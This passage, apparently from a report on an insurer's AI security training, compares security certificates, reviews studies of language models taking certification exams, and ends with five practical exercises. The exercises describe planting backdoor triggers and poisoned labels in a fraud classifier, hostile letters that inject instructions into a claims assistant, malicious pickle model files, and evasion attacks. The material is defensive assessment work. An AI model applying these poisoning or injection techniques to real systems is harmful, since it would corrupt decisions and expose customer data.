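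The restored version may cost the insurer money while the team retrains. If it misses three more false claims a day at $1,200 each, the insurer loses $36,000 over ten days. Investigators can reduce this loss by checking a larger random share of the claims the restored version labels "ordinary".

If every stored version fails the test, the team has nothing safe to restore. The head of fraud investigation should therefore keep a short set of written rules, such as sending every claim above $1,000 to an investigator, and have staff work from them for one day a year. That day will show whether the insurer has enough investigators to manage without the classifier.

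## What a certificate proves and how to fill the gaps

The insurer has to find an on-call analyst, a machine-learning lead and a head of IT who can carry out their parts of the response plan. Many applicants will offer a certificate as evidence of their ability. A certificate might help its holder get hired, show that the holder knows the subject, or mean that the holder secures systems better. The evidence is strongest for the first of these claims and weakest for the last.

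Evidence that employers value certificates is easily mistaken for evidence of competence. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), for example, treats employers' hiring preferences and higher pay as confirmation that certificates indicate competence. But an employer may prefer certificate holders simply because a certificate is quick to check on a CV.

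### Getting hired

Estimates of how many cybersecurity job advertisements ask for a certificate vary widely. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (Ullah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that 50.2% of 12,161 advertisements, collected in June and July 2022 largely from US and Australian job boards, expected some professional certificate. *Programs.com Releases New Study on Cybersecurity Certification Requirements in 2026* (2026), a press release from a careers website, reports that 74.8% of 2,694 advertisements named none of 20 well-known certificates and 6.9% required one. *We Reviewed 10,584 Cybersecurity Job Postings*, an Access Cyber blog post about entry-level and junior jobs, puts the share asking for a certificate at 83%.

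The methods probably explain much of the difference. Programs.com counted only the certificates on its list, and junior applicants have less experience to show in place of a certificate. Someone deciding whether to take an exam would learn more by reading 50 advertisements for the job they want and counting separately how many list the certificate as "required" and how many as "preferred". Employers named CISSP more often than any other certificate in both the 2022 and 2026 counts.

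Surveys give a more favourable picture, but certifying bodies run many of them. In December 2024, ISC2 surveyed 929 hiring managers in six countries. ISC2 (2025) reports that 89% would consider a junior candidate whose only qualification was an entry-level security certificate, and 90% would consider one with only IT work experience. Some managers may not fully understand the certificates they ask for, since 34% wanted entry-level candidates to have CISSP, which requires five years of paid work.

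ISC2 also surveyed 1,533 certificate holders between December 2025 and January 2026. In *Cybersecurity Career Accelerator* (2026), 67% of them call their vendor-neutral certificates "very impactful" for their careers, and almost as many say the same of work experience. Everyone in the sample had at least one such certificate, and 91% of those with jobs were in managerial roles, so the survey missed people who took an exam and never found work in security.

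A survey by IANS, a security research firm, and the recruiter Artico Search was less favourable. Of 515 security professionals, 79% held a certificate, but 44% said certificates had made little or no difference to their careers (IANS, *The Cybersecurity Skills Gap Isn't What You Think*, 2026). Asked which certificates had helped, 62% named CISSP and 17% named Security+.

Certificates matter most clearly in US defence jobs. The defence department's manual 8140.03, from 2023, sorts cyber jobs into work roles and sets qualifications for each. Staff can meet the basic requirement with an approved certificate, a degree or training. Security+ counts for some of these roles, which Abnormal AI's *Which Cybersecurity Certifications Do Employers Value Most?* (2026) gives as a reason for the steady demand for it. But a certificate isn't sufficient here either, because staff must also demonstrate on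 the job that they can do the work.

Employers want AI security skills but have barely begun to ask for certificates in them. ISC2 surveyed 16,029 practitioners and decision-makers in May and June 2025, and *Cybersecurity Skills Gaps Now Outpace Headcount Shortages, ISC2 Workforce Study Finds* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2025) reports that AI and cloud security were the skills most in demand. But a job-board search described in The Career Compass (2026), a careers newsletter, found almost no advertisements that named SecAI+ four months after its launch, while tens of thousands mentioned AI security. One person's search is weak evidence, and employers usually take a while to notice a new certificate.

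### What a pass shows about knowledge

A pass is reasonable evidence that someone knew the material on the day of the exam. Morris, Spires and colleagues (2024) explain in a discussion paper for NICE, NIST's cybersecurity education programme, that multiple-choice exams let a certifying body check many people cheaply against a known baseline. The body sets the pass mark at the level of a minimally qualified candidate. An employer learns only that the candidate reached that mark, not by how much or on which topics.

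Someone can also know a term without understanding the idea behind it. *Experiences and Lessons Learned Creating and Validating Concept Inventories for Cybersecurity* (2020) describes CISSP, Security+ and Certified Ethical Hacker as "mostly informational, not conceptual". One common misconception it mentions is that encryption is a foolproof security solution. A candidate who believes this could still correctly identify which key decrypts a message. At the insurer, the same person might encrypt the 50,000 claims and conclude that nobody can learn anything about them from the model.

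That description predates the latest exams, and Security+ does include hands-on questions. But CompTIA doesn't publish results by question, so an employer can't tell whether a candidate did well on those or passed mainly on recall.

### Language models take the exams

Language models can now answer enough multiple-choice questions to reach the pass mark on many certification exams. *CyberCertBench* (Keppler, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested models on 437 questions for certificates in Cisco networking, Fortinet security products, and industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power grids. It used 80% as a typical pass mark, which the best models met on the Cisco questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed on a formal standard for industrial systems, with 81%, and no model scored above 62.4% on configuring Fortinet products. The newest models tested date from around the release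 of GPT-5 in 2025, so current ones may do better.

Even very small models answered many of the questions correctly. To make a harder test, Keppler and colleagues took three models small enough to run on a laptop, with 3 or 4 billion parameters each, and removed every question that at least two of them got right. This removed 109 of the 200 Cisco questions, compared with about 31 if the models had guessed independently among four options.

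The models probably answered some questions from memory, since the questions came from public websites where people share exam questions and may have been in the training data. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) tested 60 models on 1,171 questions from 30 exams. To check for memorization, it retested the best models on reworded questions, and their scores fell.

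Models have also done well on privacy exams. In *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (2025), two models scored 92.2% on questions for a certificate in privacy technology, where 83.3% is a definite pass for a person. But no model scored above 66.7% on the questions about emerging technologies or those about privacy-enhancing techniques.

None of these studies used questions from Security+, CISSP or SecAI+, and Keppler and colleagues left out questions with images or drag-and-drop tasks. The results still suggest that recall alone is a poor reason to hire someone. An analyst who forgets what "excessive agency" means can ask a chatbot for the definition, but she still has to notice the problem in the insurer's assistant.

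A person's score suggests other abilities that a model's score doesn't, provided the person learned the material by working with it. Someone who studied networks for 100 hours, for example, has probably configured a few. The score no longer suggests those abilities if the candidate memorised leaked questions, or if an employer sends applicants a multiple-choice test to take at home, since a chatbot can answer it for them.

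### Securing systems better

Few studies have compared certificates with security results. Ukpere and Brown (2018), in *Examining the Level of Educational Factors on Reducing Data Security Breaches*, surveyed 101 information security managers in Illinois about their qualifications and about breaches at their organisations from 2012 to 2017. The number of certificates had a correlation of 0.315 with breaches, so one accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other.

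It isn't clear whether managers with more certificates had fewer breaches or more. Ukpere and Brown write that these managers had a greater reduction in breaches, but their results table gives the variable as the number of breaches, in which case the positive correlation would mean more breaches. They also conclude that experience helps, although its correlation of 0.115 was not statistically significant. Even a clear result for certificates wouldn't show that they caused the difference, because a company that pays for exams may also pay for better equipment.

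Security expertise in general is hard to link to better results. *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) found that experienced professionals were not clearly better than students specialising in security at assessing software vulnerabilities. The study did not isolate the effect of certificates, and it covered only one of many security tasks.

Opinions on certificates often come from companies with something to sell. ISC2 (2026) claims in its summary of the 2026 survey that many respondents reported better job performance, but the chart of results in the full report has no such item. The report's text gives 69% for an improved ability to "complete" roles or projects, while the chart has "compete for roles or projects", which is about getting work. A less favorable survey, described in an article hosted by NIST, comes from Immersive Labs, which sells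 training exercises. Only 32% of the more than 570 security leaders surveyed called certificates effective at mitigating threats.

No published study appears to test whether certificate holders are better at securing AI systems. A fair test would offer a course and exam to a random half of a group of security staff, then give everyone the same practical tasks. If half of the untrained group passed the tasks and the course raised the pass rate to 70%, the study would need about 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is too many for the insurer, but a large certifying body could easily run a study of that size.

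### Arguments for and against certificates

A shared vocabulary is probably the most underrated benefit. Two analysts who have studied for Security+ can discuss least privilege or containment without first agreeing on definitions, which matters when they have an hour to stop an attack. It helps less between departments. A security analyst usually uses "backdoor" to mean a hidden way into a computer, while a machine-learning engineer may mean hidden behaviour in a model. The two could agree to "check for backdoors" and then look for different things.

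Certificates also make people study topics they would otherwise skip. This helps protect machine-learning deployments because so many real incidents came from ordinary omissions, such as DeepSeek leaving a database without a password. But because the exams cover many topics, each one, including AI, gets few questions.

A certificate shows that someone has met a minimum standard, which is useful to a manager who can't judge technical answers herself. That standard depends on which version of the exam the person took. A degree may not be a better signal. In a survey by the professional body ISACA (2025), only 27% of respondents thought university graduates were well prepared, and incident response was the most common gap.

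People need to know the basics before they can do practical work, which partly answers critics who object that exams reward recall. Some exams also test practical work. The exam for OSCP, a certificate in penetration testing, has candidates attack test systems for 24 hours. Practical exams cost more to write and mark, so they are unlikely to replace multiple choice for beginners.

A more serious objection is that the main exams change about every three years, while attacks on language-model agents change within months. Certifying bodies can add questions between versions, as ISC2 did for AI in 2025. According to Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills*, members and employers still wanted a separate AI security certificate, which ISC2 hopes to begin testing in early 2027. Much of the older material stays valid. For example, a firewall rule that keeps outsiders off a training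 cluster still works when new attacks appear.

The last objection is cost. Ullah and colleagues give exam fees of about $749 for CISSP and $760 for CISM, ISACA's certificate for security managers. Study time usually costs far more. If an employee paid $40 an hour spends 150 working hours preparing for CISSP, the employer pays $6,000 in wages before the fee. This can still be worthwhile for someone who lacks the basics, since the time goes into learning, but it is mostly wasted on someone who already knows the material and needs only the certificate. Axios' *Employers warn cyber job seekers away from certification "alphabet soup"* (2022) reported that many managers already saw no value in a long string of certificates.

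### The opposite gap

Machine-learning staff often have the reverse problem. They know how a model learns, but many have never studied how attackers get into computers.

Older surveys suggest that this gap was large. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, interviewed staff at 28 organisations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. A 2021 survey of machine-learning practitioners by Boenisch and colleagues found fairly low awareness of security and privacy. Awareness rose with years of work experience but not with level of academic education.

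Both studies predate the spread of language-model agents, and awareness has probably improved since then. The exposed Ray clusters show that the gap hadn't closed by late 2025.

Given these two gaps, the insurer should probably pair security analysts with engineers before it sends anyone on a course. In an afternoon, an analyst can show an engineer how to scan the training cluster from outside. The engineer can then show the analyst how a few false labels change the fraud classifier. Both learn on the system they have to protect, and the training takes one working day in total.

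### Which route to take

The table gives a route for each of four starting points. The study times are rough estimates, and fees vary by country and year. CompTIA's exams cost roughly $400 each in the US. The exercises are in the last part of this section.

| Starting point | Route | Fees | Time | Wrong purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer to security | Security+ SY0-801, then the exercise on incoming models | About $400 | 120 hours of study, 2 hours of exercises | CISSP |
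| Experienced security analyst | The SecAI+ objectives, with or without the exam, then all five exercises | Nothing, or about $400 with the exam | 50 hours of study, 38 hours of exercises | Another general certificate |
| Machine-learning engineer | A Security+ textbook without the exam, then the exercises on incoming models and agents | About $50 | 60 hours of study, 10 hours of exercises | SecAI+ before learning the basics |
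| Manager who hires | One exercise as a test for applicants | None | 40 hours to prepare, 1 hour to mark each applicant | A certificate for herself |

Newcomers get the most from a general certificate, because they learn from it and employers use it to sort applications. The new version of Security+ is the better choice for anyone who can take it in English. Anyone who has never used a command line should spend a few weeks learning that first, since the gap will show in a practical interview even if they have a certificate.

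An experienced analyst already knows most of what a second general certificate covers. The SecAI+ objectives are a useful reading list, and the exam is worth taking if an employer pays or a deadline helps with studying. It is a poor buy for anyone who expects it to bring job offers soon. Someone aiming for a senior post may do better with CISSP, which costs more but is far better known to employers. ISACA's AAISM, a certificate in AI security management for people who already hold CISM or CISSP, would suit the insurer's head of security better than an analyst who has to test models.

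Analysts who want to do that testing themselves need some machine learning. The training company SANS (2025) offers SEC595, a course on applied data science and machine learning for security staff. SANS courses of this length usually cost more than $8,000, so it makes sense to try a free introductory course first. An analyst who enjoys training a small classifier can then ask their employer to pay for further training.

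A machine-learning engineer usually needs the security knowledge but not the certificate. The chapters on accounts, networks, secrets and patching matter most, and the engineer can skim those on physical security. The exam is worth its fee if the engineer wants to move into a security job or work on a US defence contract that requires the certificate. SecAI+ alone would not teach the engineer the basics of server security.

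A hiring manager should treat a certificate as a reason to interview someone, but should not reject applicants for lacking one. She should ask for the exam code and date, then set a short practical test. In ISC2's hiring survey, 84% of managers said their organisations already use skills-based tests for junior applicants. Preparing an exercise and marking ten applicants' work takes 50 hours, which costs $2,000 at $40 an hour, and she can reuse most of the exercise for the next vacancy. The advertisement should require a certificate only if a law or contract does.

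### Five exercises with pass criteria

The four exams compared earlier all omit four tasks, and the two general certificates also omit a fifth, limiting what an agent may do. These exercises cover all five, and each needs only a test system and invented claims.

| Exercise | What the candidate receives | Time | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check incoming models | Ten model packages, four of them faulty: one has altered weights, one an altered template, one the wrong signer, and one a pickle file that sends a harmless message when opened | 2 hours | The candidate rejects only those four, names each fault and lets no message leave the isolated machine |
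| Restrict an agent | A test assistant with a password for the whole claims database and open internet access | 8 hours | Fifty hostile letters expose no other customer's data, reach no outside address and cause no payment above the limits, and at least 48 of 50 honest requests still succeed |
| Restore a poisoned classifier | A classifier trained on 50,000 claims, 250 of them with planted false labels for one garage, plus all dataset versions, hashes and logs | 8 hours | Inserting the garage's name changes the label on at most 5% of proven frauds, and accuracy on a verified test set is within one percentage point of the last clean version |
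| Find a backdoor | Six small classifiers, two of which have a garage's name as a trigger, and a list of 400 garages | 4 hours | The candidate identifies both classifiers and both names, and accuses none of the other four |
| Resist evasion | A classifier, its training data and 20 false claims that it labels suspicious | 16 hours | A colleague with 50 attempts per claim gets at most 5 of the 20 past the improved classifier, and it wrongly flags at most 2 more in every 100 honest claims |

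Most of the criteria have two parts because one part alone would be easy to satisfy in a useless way. A candidate could block every hostile letter by switching the assistant off, or stop all evasion by labelling every claim suspicious.

In the agent exercise, the tester should replace the language model with a simple script that carries out every instruction it reads. The result then depends only on the permissions and limits the candidate has set. With a real model, a candidate might pass just because the model happened not to follow the instructions in the letters.

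The poisoning exercise is too easy if the candidate can pass by going back one version. The tester can prevent this by planting 100 of the 250 false labels one version earlier, after checking that 100 are enough to keep the backdoor working. The candidate then has to use the log to trace the records to their source. A security analyst can do the tracing alone but may need an engineer for the retraining. It is fair to let two people take the exercise together if they would work together in a real incident.

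For the evasion exercise, the colleague should first attack the original classifier with the same number of attempts. If only four false claims get past it, the candidate has nothing to improve and the colleague needs harder claims.

Morris and colleagues warn that practical tests take a lot of work to build, and they ask whether another expert would give the same score. Numerical criteria help with scoring, but they don't show whether the candidate did the work, and a coding agent could probably do much of these exercises. Banning such tools would be unrealistic, because staff will use them at work. The assessor can instead spend ten minutes changing one condition and asking what the candidate would do. For example, if the log from the poisoning exercise had been missing, a good candidate would explain which records they could still trust and why.
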